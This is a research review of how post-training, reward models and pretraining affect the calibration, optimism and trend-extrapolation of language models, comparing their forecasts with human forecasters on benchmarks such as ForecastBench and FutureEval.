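Comparing a model before and after post-training can show that post-training changed its answers, but not where the change originally came from, because people who read columns, or models trained on columns, may have written the example answers used in post-training.

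### Calibration on factual questions

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, the best-known early account of the problem, documented that the model lost calibration when OpenAI trained it on human preferences. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, checked the public reports for nine newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results in any. Most of the evidence therefore comes from outside researchers, who can only compare versions of open models.

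Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, separated the effect of post-training from that of the chat template. They took six pairs of models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, and gave them questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Each chat model took the test twice, once with the base model's plain prompt and once with its chat template. These are the averages over the six pairs:

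| Version and prompt | Accuracy | ECE of answer probabilities | ECE of stated percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, plain prompt | 68% | 0.06 | 0.39 |
| Chat, plain prompt | 72% | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| Chat, chat template | 73% | 0.22 | 0.61 |

Post-training tripled the calibration error of the answer probabilities even without the template, and using the template increased it only slightly more. The paper describes the column for these probabilities as covering all four options of each question. But one model's Brier score of 0.416 is too high for that, so the column probably covers only the chosen answers.

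Stated percentages matter more for forecasting, because people usually ask a model for a number. To get them, the researchers showed the models each of the four options in turn and asked how confident they were that it was correct. A model that said 25% every time would have had an ECE of zero, but the base models' ECE was 0.39, about two-thirds of the chat models'. Much of the problem with stated numbers therefore seems to exist before post-training. One plausible reason, which would be an effect of web text but not of pundits' predictions, is that whatever follows "Answer:" on a web page is usually correct, so a base model gives high confidence to any option in that position.

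Huang and colleagues tested five pairs of base and chat models on 22,267 trivia questions without answer options. The base models made between 38 and 104 confident errors and the chat models between 560 and 2,061, or 10 to 35 times as many per pair. These ratios overstate the change because the chat models also gave many more confident answers that were right. Of the answers with an average probability of at least 95%, about 3% to 4% were wrong for the base models and 11% to 26% for the chat models. A calibrated model would get at most 5% of these answers wrong, and only the base models stayed within that limit.

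When Huang and colleagues gave three chat models the plain prompt, about half of the increase in confident errors disappeared for Mistral-7B, two-thirds for Qwen3-8B and 85% for Llama-3-8B. These results don't support their claim that most of the increase comes from changes in the model rather than from the template. Even with the plain prompt, though, the chat models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as their base versions.

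The chat models in that study also answered fewer questions correctly, which could explain part of their overconfidence. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by comparing the token probabilities that the chat and base versions gave to the same answers, all written by the chat model. On TriviaQA, the ECE was 0.17 with the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B and 0.03 with the base version. Two other model families showed the same pattern. But all three base models were poorly calibrated on a second question set, Natural Questions, with an ECE of 0.23 to 0.32.

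### The model's own answer and the user's

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also tested whether chat models are more confident in answers presented as their own. They put the same answer in either the assistant's message or the user's message, then asked the model how confident it was that the answer was correct. Stated confidence averaged 18 percentage points higher when the answer was in the assistant's message. The difference ranged from under 2 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 35 points for Qwen3 30B, and was 11 points for GPT-5.2.

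The researchers supplied the answers, including the wrong ones, so the effect doesn't depend on the model having chosen the answer. They suggest that a model treats having given an answer as evidence that the answer is right. But models were also too confident in the user's answers. Confidence in a question's four options should add up to 100%. The total averaged 135% to 243% for the user's answers and 198% to 315% for the model's own, depending on how the researchers asked for the confidence ratings.

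A forecasting question such as "What is the probability that the prime minister will lose the vote?" gives the model no earlier answer to be consistent with. The effect is more likely when a prompt asks for a Yes or No first and then for a confidence level. It could also arise when a model reasons to a verdict before writing a number, though the study didn't test forecasts.

### How training can reward confidence

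Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, argue that training on rewards makes token probabilities more extreme. Suppose answer A is right 60% of the time on some type of question and answer B is right 40% of the time. If the model gets a reward of 1 for a right answer and gives answer A with probability x, its expected reward is

0.6x + 0.4(1 − x) = 0.4 + 0.2x.

This is highest at x = 1, so training pushes the model toward always answering A, and its token probability for A approaches 100% even though A is right only 60% of the time.

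Training on preferences can have a similar effect. A common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), uses pairs of answers in which a person or another model preferred one to the other. The penalty for each pair is

ln(1 + R^(−β)),

where R is the factor by which training has raised the odds of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and β is a constant that the developer sets. With β = 0.1, the penalty is 0.69 at the start (R = 1), 0.58 when R reaches 10 and 0.41 when R reaches 1,000. It keeps falling as R grows, so the formula sets no limit on how strongly the model should favour one answer, even if the rater had only a slight preference.

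Both arguments concern token probabilities, so they don't explain why a chat model would write "I'm certain" or "90%". The training would have to favour confident wording for a model to write this way.

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, found signs that training on human preferences makes models express more certainty. They prompted three versions of GPT-3, and base and chat versions of LLaMA 2, to give an answer and a level of certainty. Base models, and the GPT-3 version tuned only on example answers, hedged more often than they expressed certainty. Models trained on human preferences expressed certainty more often than they hedged.

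The researchers then examined a reward model, which learns to predict the answers people prefer and supplies the scores used in later training. They gave it questions about capital cities, each followed by only the opening words of an answer. These openings didn't name a city, so the reward model could only be scoring the wording. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, expressions of certainty 0.82, and hedges such as "I think it's" −1.86.

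The human ratings used to train the reward model showed a much weaker pattern. Hedges appeared in 4.47% of the preferred texts and 5.02% of the rejected ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly rarer in the preferred texts (2.72% against 2.95%), so raters disliked hedging a little but didn't favour strong claims. Raters may also have rejected some hedged answers for being wrong, since elsewhere in the study models' hedged answers were right 32% of the time and their confident answers 53%.

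Reward models can favour high stated probabilities as well as confident wording. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024), as cited by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, found that reward models often prefer high-confidence responses whether or not they are correct. A model trained with such a reward model could learn to write "95%" more often without learning when 95% is justified.

Studies disagree about which stage of post-training harms calibration most. Huang and colleagues followed Llama-3.1-8B through the three stages of the Tülu 3 recipe. The share of its confident answers that were wrong rose from 4% to 8% after training on example answers, to 12% after training on preferences, and to 13% after training with rewards for answers that a program could check. Tan and colleagues also found that every stage made OLMo 2 less calibrated. But *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*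 (2023) found that training on example answers hurt calibration, while later training on human preferences added little further harm.

Xie and colleagues used example answers to repair the calibration of a chat version of Qwen3-4B that had already gone through reward training. Training on these examples reduced its average ECE from 0.163 to 0.034, while DPO and further reward training made its confidence less reliable. The examples covered the same seven tasks as the test and included questions about whether an answer was correct. Ordinary example conversations don't give a model this practice, which may explain why they harmed calibration in the other studies.

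### Outcomes that nobody can know in advance

*Evaluating language models as risk scores* (2024) is closer to forecasting than the tests of factual knowledge are, because it tests how models estimate the probability of uncertain outcomes, including one related to a person's income. When the models chose between options, the base versions were underconfident, with probabilities close to 50%, and the chat versions were overconfident, often with probabilities near 0 or 100%. When the researchers asked for a number instead, the base models were more overconfident, and the chat models showed almost no bias in either direction.

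This result conflicts with the MMLU test, where post-training made stated percentages worse. The difference may come from the task, since models judged a given answer in the MMLU test but answered questions about an outcome in the risk-score study. The risk-score study is closer to numerical forecasting, and it suggests that post-training may reduce overconfidence in such forecasts.

No published study appears to compare base and chat models on resolvable questions about future events. The closest are a comparison of Llama models on growth series, which the next section covers, and OptimismBench, whose questions are about invented situations.

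### OptimismBench

Cho and Koshiyama wrote 60 short scenarios about everyday life, study, work projects, business, public policy and health. In one, a student is preparing for an exam and has attended most classes, but finds some topics less familiar. The model gives the probability that the student passes. In a separate conversation, it gives the probability that the student does not pass. The score for each pair, called Skew, is

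Skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure)) = P(success) + P(failure) − 100.

If a model is consistent, its two probabilities add up to 100% and its Skew is zero. The paper calls a positive Skew optimistic and a negative one pessimistic. Every model had a Skew of zero on control questions that stated the chance of success, such as an acceptance rate of 25%.

The main test covered 16 chat models from eight companies. Fourteen had a positive average Skew, from +4.2 for Gemini Pro 3.1 to +16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash. The exceptions were Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7).

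Cho and Koshiyama also compared eleven pairs of base and chat models:

| Model | Base | Chat | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +14.6 | +9.0 | −5.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −12.4 | −21.4 | −9.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.4 | −15.5 | −15.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | +16.1 | +2.1 | −14.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | +16.1 | −0.1 | −16.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −33.7 | +7.3 | +40.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −6.4 | +18.7 | +25.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.9 | +21.9 | +20.0 |
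| Llama-3.1-70B | −3.1 | +12.2 | +15.2 |
| Gemma-2-2b | −17.5 | +36.0 | +53.5 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | +8.0 | +5.2 | −2.8 |

Post-training lowered the score of every Qwen model and raised the score of every Llama model. The paper concludes that post-training sets the direction of the bias, and that this direction depends on the model family. But models in a family share much of their post-training recipe, so the five Qwen models are not five independent tests. Unreadable answers are also a problem for some pairs. Only about 60% of the replies from the two larger Llama base models contained a usable number, and only 11% of those from the Mistral base model did.

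### Optimism or yes-bias?

Skew adds the two probabilities, so swapping them doesn't change the score. A model has a Skew of +15 whether it gives success 70% and failure 45% or the reverse. In the paper's opening example, a model gives a startup a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure. Its Skew is −15, which counts as pessimistic even though the model gives success a much higher probability than failure.

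A positive Skew is still evidence of an error. Success and failure can't both happen, so if their probabilities add up to more than 100%, at least one of them is too high. This is a yes-bias, and a negative Skew is the opposite, a bias toward No. To see whether a model leans toward good outcomes, the two answers have to be combined so that the yes-bias cancels out:

implied chance of success = (P(success) + 100 − P(failure)) / 2.

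The paper reports the two probabilities separately for six chat models, from a pilot with five runs per question. The last column below shows the formula's result for these probabilities.

| Model | P(success) | P(failure) | Skew | Implied chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3 | 55.8 | +13.1 | 50.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2 | 55.5 | +9.7 | 49.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8 | 56.4 | +6.1 | 46.7 |
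| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8 | 51.2 | +5.0 | 51.3 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1 | 55.6 | +3.8 | 46.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4 | 48.9 | −7.7 | 47.3 |

Three of the five "optimistic" models rated failure as more likely than success. Haiku and Gemini Pro gave success a slightly lower implied chance than the "pessimistic" Sonnet did. Skew varies by 21 points across the six models, but the implied chance of success varies by only 5 points, so the models differ mainly in yes-bias.

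Only GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini Flash 3 leaned toward success, by 1.5 and 2.6 points. The scenarios are invented and have no outcomes, so even this lean isn't evidence of optimism. All six models would be too optimistic if 40% of such ventures succeeded in reality, and too pessimistic if 60% did.

For the base and chat pairs, the paper gives only the combined score, Skew. The base version of Llama-3.2-1B scored −33.7, so its two probabilities added up to about 66%, or 33% for each outcome on average. This isn't pessimism, because the score combines the probabilities of both outcomes. The chat version of Gemma-2-2b gave each outcome 68% on average. Such small models may also have overlooked the "not" in the second question and answered both questions the same way. Post-training didn't reliably make the probabilities more consistent, since it moved Skew closer to zero in five pairs and further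 away in six.

The base scores also give little support to the idea that web text creates a general yes-bias. Five of the eleven base models had a negative Skew. Even within the Qwen3 family, whose models presumably learned from much the same text, scores ranged from −12.4 for the smallest model to +16.1 for the two largest. We don't yet know whether base models lean toward good outcomes, but Cho and Koshiyama have released all the responses, so anyone could calculate the implied chance of success for the eleven pairs. Comparing the base and chat versions would then show whether post-training raised that chance, but not whether either version's estimate was too high.

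## Optimism and trend-following in numerical forecasts

Unlike OptimismBench's invented scenarios, stock returns, house prices and disease counts have recorded outcomes. Researchers can hide which company or country the numbers describe so that a model can't recall what happened. Optimism makes forecasts of these numbers too favourable whatever the recent trend, while extrapolation carries the trend too far, whether it is good or bad.

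### Stock returns

Chen, Green and colleagues (2024), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o up to ten years of monthly returns for an unnamed asset and asked it to forecast the next month's return. They repeated this for 10,000 combinations of a stock and a month. The forecasts looked too optimistic, averaging 2.2% when the returns that followed averaged 1.15%. The model looked good at judging risk, since 76.9% of returns fell inside the ranges it gave, which were meant to contain 80% of them.

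The latest version of *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2025) reports less favourable results for ChatGPT's risk estimates. In a new sample of 485 forecasts, its 80% ranges contained only 69.3% of returns. Ranges taken directly from past returns would have contained 78.0%, close to the 79.0% in the larger sample, so the new sample wasn't much harder to forecast. In an earlier survey, only 36% of returns fell within company finance chiefs' 80% ranges, though they were forecasting the whole market rather than single stocks.

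The average one-month forecast in the new sample was 2.0%, while the past returns in the prompt averaged 1.38% and the returns that followed averaged 1.12%. When the researchers asked for the average monthly return over the next ten years, GPT-4o's forecasts averaged 4.11%, which compounds to about 62% a year. GPT-4o almost never forecast a one-month loss, which is sensible for an average return but accounts for part of the gap between its one-month forecasts and the actual returns. Its higher forecasts were also too high.

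GPT-4o overestimated the average return but underestimated how often returns would be very high. About 19% of returns were above the top of its range and 11% were below the bottom, when each share should have been 10%. Its optimism also depended heavily on how the data was presented. Forecasts made from a bar chart of returns were 1.76 percentage points higher than forecasts made from a price chart of the same stock, and the price-chart forecasts were below the historical average. This difference is almost three times the 0.62-point gap between GPT-4o's average forecast and the past average.

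### Extrapolation in stock rankings

Chen and colleagues studied extrapolation using 1,283 contests from Forcerank, a website where people ranked ten stocks by their expected return over the next week. GPT-4o ranked the same stocks from 12 weeks of unlabelled returns. A ranking can't be optimistic overall, because moving one stock up moves another down, so this test isolates extrapolation from optimism.

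The researchers fitted both sets of rankings with the formula

forecast rank = 5.5 + λ₁ × (weighted average of past returns),

where 10 is the best rank and each week's weight is λ₂ times that of the week after it. They measure extrapolation by λ₁(1 − λ₂), which is roughly the effect of the latest week's return. It was 38.03 for GPT-4o and 12.19 for people. If a stock's latest weekly return had been ten percentage points higher, GPT-4o would have ranked it about 3.8 places higher, and people about 1.2 places higher.

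Stocks that had recently done well tended to do slightly worse the next week, so both sets of rankings were tilted in the wrong direction. The threefold difference in the size of the tilt is less meaningful because people could also use news about the companies, while GPT-4o had only past returns.

Extrapolation was hard to remove with instructions. In a separate test, GPT-4o predicted whether the American stock market would rise or fall over six months. A prompt that summarized research on investors' extrapolation reduced the weight GPT-4o gave to the latest month's return from 9.17 to 6.21. A general instruction to avoid human biases had little effect.

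Larger models did better on a similar task in Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*. They gave classic psychology experiments to 12 models from four companies. Of ten questions about beliefs, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten correctly, its smaller sibling Gemini 1.5 Flash five, and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro two. Six of the models could read graphs, and the researchers showed these models 40 values of a random series and asked for the next ones. The series followed

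xₜ = μ + ρxₜ₋₁ + noise,

where ρ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of one value's movement carries over to the next. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash made forecasts that implied too high a ρ, as people do. The forecasts of the larger GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro implied a ρ close to the true one.

Greater capability doesn't reliably remove extrapolation. GPT-4o, which produced the stock rankings, counts as a smaller model in that study, but when Chen and colleagues repeated their market test with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a newer and stronger model, it gave similar weights to past returns.

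### A score for the whole range of outcomes

On some series, more capable models do worse. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, found this for quantities that grow faster and faster and then stop growing or fall. They asked each model for five values, which the outcome should have a 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% chance of staying below. They scored these forecasts with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

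CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ y])² dz.

Here y is the outcome, F(z) is the forecast probability that the outcome is z or less, and 1[z ≥ y] equals 1 when z is at least y and 0 otherwise. At each z, the squared term is the Brier score for the question "Will the outcome be z or less?", and the integral adds up these scores over every possible z. A lower CRPS is better. If the forecast is a single number, the CRPS is its distance from the outcome.

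The CRPS can rank two forecasts differently from the score on a yes-or-no question. Suppose a state has 200 measles cases in a given week. Model A forecast an 80% chance of 200 cases and a 20% chance of 2,000. Model B forecast a 90% chance of 200 cases and a 10% chance of 100,000.

| | Chance of more than 1,000 cases | Brier score | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20% | 0.04 | 0.2² × 1,800 = 72 |
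| Model B | 10% | 0.01 | 0.1² × 99,800 = 998 |

Model B wins on the yes-or-no question because it gave a lower probability to something that didn't happen. The Brier score for that question would be the same whether B's high figure were 1,001 or a billion. The CRPS keeps rising with the high figure, so B loses badly on that measure.

### Simulated epidemics and real data

Merrill and colleagues simulated 50 epidemics in which infections grew exponentially until a public health measure slowed transmission. Models received the first 60 days as unlabelled numbers and forecast up to 210 days ahead. Growth of 20% a day for 210 days would multiply cases by about 42 quadrillion, but the largest simulated population was one million.

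The researchers then correlated each model's accuracy with its rank on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. A correlation of 1 would mean that more capable models always forecast better, and −1 that they always forecast worse. The correlation was −0.62 for the epidemics but +0.61 for series that grew in a straight line and then dropped, so a sudden drop alone doesn't explain why more capable models tended to forecast the epidemics worse. Elsewhere, the paper reports the straight-line correlation as +0.52 and describes it as null, but it never reports a negative correlation for these series.

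The researchers repeated the test on real data, first as bare numbers and then with a description of what the numbers were:

| Data | Correlation with bare numbers | Change after naming the data |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated epidemics | −0.62 | +0.24 |
| COVID-19 cases, 60 countries | −0.54 | +0.88 |
| House prices, 19 American cities | −0.67 | +0.86 |
| Consumer prices, 12 hyperinflations | −0.59 | 0.00 |
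| Measles, 1,339 seasons in American states | −0.42 | +0.36 |
| Influenza, 50 regional seasons | +0.14 | Not tested |

The COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation series were chosen because their growth was known to have ended. The house-price data, for example, stopped in December 2005, shortly before the crash. Any model that followed the trend had to do badly, so these results don't show how often trend-following fails.

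The measles data is a fairer test because it includes every usable season from 1928 to 1962. The correlation there was +0.64 for forecasts two weeks ahead and −0.42 for forecasts 16 weeks ahead. But without the three models made by Mistral, the 16-week correlation weakens to −0.20, which could easily be chance.

The measles forecasts were also usually too low. At 16 weeks, on average, only 21% of outcomes fell below the models' 90th-percentile forecasts, when 90% should have. More capable models gave wider ranges and came closer to 90%, but their average scores were worse because some of their forecasts were far too high. Three models had an average CRPS above 100,000 cases, while Mistral's models averaged around 400.

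Neither optimism nor anxiety about measles can explain these errors, because the models received the case counts without a label and so had no indication that higher numbers were bad. Even with a label, a forecast of ever-rising measles cases or inflation wouldn't be optimistic. In these studies, only the stock forecasts lean toward a welcome outcome, at least for people who own stocks.

### Why yes-or-no scores hide the error

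Merrill and colleagues also compared the two kinds of score on a strategy game, in which models forecast quantities such as a civilization's treasury or population. For the quantities that often declined, the correlation between capability and accuracy was −0.51 with the CRPS. When the researchers used the same forecasts to calculate the probability that each quantity would exceed its typical value, and scored those probabilities with the Brier score, the correlation was +0.50.

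The choice of threshold doesn't explain this. For measles at 16 weeks, the researchers tried nine thresholds, from a value that 10% of outcomes stayed below to one that 90% stayed below, and more capable models had better Brier scores at all nine. The largest penalties come from thresholds so far above almost any real outcome that a question writer would have no reason to ask about them, so the error wouldn't show up in scores on ForecastBench and similar benchmarks. This may not matter to a hospital that needs only the chance of exceeding its capacity to decide whether to open one extra ward, but it matters to a planner ordering vaccine, who needs to know how large the outbreak could be.

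### Model size and post-training

Capable models differ from weaker ones in size, training text and post-training, among other things. To separate the effects of size and post-training, Merrill and colleagues compared base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. Each model received only the numbers from 100 simulated epidemics and 100 straight-line series, and continued each series ten times. The table gives the error (CRPS) 210 steps ahead, with the most extreme series left out of the averages.

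| Model | Epidemics, median | Epidemics, average | Straight lines, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B base | 190 | 3,100 | 6.0 |
| 70B chat | 230 | 1.1 million | 7.3 |
| 405B base | 680 | 67,000 | 5.8 |
| 405B chat | 23,000 | 3.6 × 10¹⁶ | 5.8 |

Greater size and post-training each made the epidemic forecasts worse, and the two together made them much worse than either alone. The chat version's error was more than ten times the base version's in 41% of epidemics for the smaller model and 63% for the larger one. Post-training barely changed the smaller model's median error, so the harm was mostly in a large minority of series. At 16 steps ahead, the four models had similar errors.

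The base models already overshot on some epidemics, and the larger one overshot more, so part of the error comes from pretraining. The effect of post-training is harder to interpret. The researchers gave the chat models a bare list without a chat template so that all four models had the same input, but people rarely use chat models this way. Meta's post-training also combined several steps, and the comparison can't show which one caused the harm.

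### Growth stories or number patterns

Chen and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's extrapolation to its training text, which includes much financial commentary written by people who extrapolate. When they asked GPT-4o to explain its market forecasts, it mostly pointed to recent positive returns and upward momentum, as a market commentator might. However, a model can write a conventional explanation for an answer it reached in another way.

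Most of the evidence fits pattern completion better, meaning that a model continues a list of numbers as similar lists usually continue. GPT-4o extrapolated about as strongly when Chen and colleagues relabelled the stock returns as changes in cash flow, but this is weak evidence because people tell growth stories about cash flow too. Chen and colleagues' simulated market returns are more informative. The weight on the latest month was 6.6 when each return tended to resemble the one before it and 5.9 when each tended to reverse it, so the model hardly responded to the pattern in the data. The simulated epidemics are the clearest evidence, because those prompts contained no words that could suggest a growth story.

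Telling models what the data measured improved the more capable models' forecasts on four of the five datasets where Merrill and colleagues tried it, and on COVID-19 it reversed the correlation. If growth stories were the main cause, it should have made forecasts worse. Training text about epidemics and housing crashes apparently counteracted the models' tendency to extend the trend in the numbers.

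Hyperinflation was the exception, even though the models knew about the crises. Four models recognized the crisis in 46 of 48 direct questions about the episodes. When Claude Opus 4.6 forecast Brazilian prices for the late 1980s, it wrote that a currency reform could stabilize them but still followed the trend, and its median forecasts were about seven million times too high.

A model could learn pattern completion from web text, because it has to learn somewhere how lists of numbers continue. But the source would then be tables and data files rather than pundits' columns.

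The cause of the optimism about stock returns is harder to identify because the prompt described the numbers as returns on a financial asset. Researchers could give a model the same 120 numbers but describe them as monthly changes in accident rates. If its forecasts were still above the past average, the cause would be a general tendency to forecast high, but if they were below it, the cause would be a tendency to forecast the more welcome outcome.

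### When the trend continues

Following a growth trend is a mistake only if the growth stops. In AI, growth has continued or sped up, and careful forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the results that AI systems later achieved on four tests, and experts gave 24.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* One of those results was a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance.

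The same superforecasters and experts were too optimistic about green technology, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. For the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, the median forecast was $4.50 per kilogram among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts, but the actual cost was $7.50. Like Tetlock's experts, individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule that extended current trends.

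More recent forecasts have fared no better. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares several with what happened:

| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of hard maths problems | 32% solved (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% solved (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
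| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's two forecasts were higher than most people's. On the programming test, the cutoff for the most bullish quarter of superforecasters was only 60% by 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*.

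The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, famous problems with million-dollar prizes, in about 2054. A year later, the median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. Todd notes that OpenAI published an AI solution to one in September 2026, though full validation could take several years.

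Extending the trend was also sometimes too cautious. In January 2026, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra guessed that by the end of the year AI would succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours. By March, after a new model had reached an estimated 12 hours, she expected more than 100 by the end of the year, she writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). The 12-hour estimate was very uncertain, with a range from 5 to 66 hours.

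These misses all reflect the same acceleration, so they are not independent tests. A forecaster who expected that acceleration would have got nearly all of these forecasts right, but might still be poor at forecasting anything else. Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that people who took AI's growth curves seriously predicted its capabilities well but did much worse on politics and culture.

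Todd also found that AI company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. What they expected within six months generally took six to 18 months. On this subject, a model that copied promotional text would have forecast better than one that copied superforecasters, so promotional optimism in training text doesn't always make forecasts worse.

AI forecasters, like human ones, seem to have underestimated AI progress. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), they now match or beat top human forecasters on ordinary questions, but in the summer of 2026 both groups gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. A single event can't show that 5% was unreasonable, though Alexander describes underestimates of AI progress as a yearly pattern. The models may have learned caution from human forecasters, or their training text may have ended before the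 latest advances. Researchers could give a model past AI results first as unlabeled numbers and then with their names. Comparing the two sets of forecasts would help separate the influence of the trend from that of text about AI.

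## Live forecasting benchmarks and what they show about overconfidence

A live benchmark collects forecasts of events that haven't happened yet, then scores them once the outcomes are known. It is the most direct test of whether models trained on web text are overconfident about the future. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, and Metaculus runs FutureEval. Both compare AI systems with skilled human forecasters, and by summer 2026 neither showed a clear difference between the best AI systems and the best humans.

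### Why the questions must be unresolved

Waiting for outcomes is slow, so many researchers instead backtest models by asking about events that happened after their training data ended. Information about the outcome can still reach a model that is supposed to forecast it, a problem called leakage. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways this happens.

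The choice of questions can reveal their answers. For example, a researcher in 2025 who wants questions with known answers might pick one from 2021, "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100 years old?" She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the answer could only be known by 2025 if she had already died. A model that knows the test is in 2025 can therefore deduce that the answer is No. In one published question set, at least 10% of the questions were trivial for similar reasons.

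Search tools also leak information about later events, even with a date limit. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and limited results to before December 2018, pages about the city's Institute of Virology ranked high, although the institute became famous only during the pandemic.

Researchers can also misjudge which events a model's training data covers. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, tested six models on 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. They treated every question that resolved from 30 June 2025 onward as new to all four Claude models, but they list Claude Sonnet 4.6's training data as running to January 2026. The mistake seems to have made little difference, since Sonnet 4.6 had a Brier score of 0.189 on those questions and its predecessor had 0.186.

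Leakage can hide overconfidence. If a model's training data partly reveals an outcome, a 95% forecast will usually be right, so the model looks well calibrated even if it assigns 95% just as readily to events it has no information about. Live questions prevent this because their outcomes haven't happened yet, but a model can still find other people's forecasts.

### How ForecastBench works

In the original design of *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025), the organisers release a new set of questions every two weeks, and developers have 24 hours to submit forecasts. "Market questions" come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. A program uses regularly updated data to write "dataset questions", such as whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% by a given date. For each dataset question, developers submit up to eight probabilities, for dates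 from a week to ten years away.

The human forecasts date from July 2024, when superforecasters and members of the public answered 200 of the questions. The benchmark uses the median forecast of each group. Newer models have answered different questions, so the institute adjusts the scores for difficulty. For market questions, according to Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, an analysis of the benchmark's public code and data, the adjustment is

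adjusted score = forecaster's Brier score − Brier score of the market price on the day forecasts were due.

A negative adjusted score means the forecaster did better than the market. The 39 superforecasters' median scored 0.083 on the 57 market questions that have since resolved, and the market scored 0.100, so their adjusted score is −0.017.

### How FutureEval works

FutureEval collects new human forecasts each season. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* covers the season from January to April 2026, when 173 bots competed on 297 questions. Metaculus opened one question every two hours and gave the bots 90 minutes to answer it. Ten professional forecasters, chosen by Metaculus for their track records, answered 99 of the same questions. They had three days for each and could discuss the questions with one another. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots.

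To choose a bot team without favouring bots that got lucky on the shared questions, Metaculus ranked the bots on the other 198 and took the top ten. It then combined each team's forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions. If the answer is Yes, the bot team's score is

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability).

The bots are scored against the professionals with a version of the log score. If the bots gave 60% to an event that happened and the professionals gave it 70%, the bots score −15. On numerical questions, the system rejects forecasts that put almost no probability inside the question's range, which may keep out some of the wildly high forecasts that Merrill and colleagues found.

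### From a clear deficit to parity

In the first round of ForecastBench, the best models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo, did only about as well as the median member of the public. Even with news articles and the crowd's forecasts, the models did significantly worse than the superforecasters (p < 0.001).

The gap then shrank steadily. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reported an adjusted Brier score of 0.117 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.102 for a preview of Grok 4.20 a year later. The superforecasters still led by 0.017, and the institute estimated that models would catch up in November 2026, with a range from January 2026 to November 2027. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) claimed that its system had already caught up.

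*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (Forecasting Research Institute, July 2026) found that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, and that Cassi's ranked above them on market questions. The p-value for Cassi was 0.41, meaning that if the two were equally accurate, a gap at least as large in the superforecasters' favour would arise by chance 41% of the time. The p-values for the xAI and Google systems were 0.14 to 0.16, which is weaker evidence of parity because a real gap could easily produce such values.

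FutureEval shows a more sudden change. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, lists the bot team's average score in each comparison with the professionals:

| Season | Bot team's score | Clear win for professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
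| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

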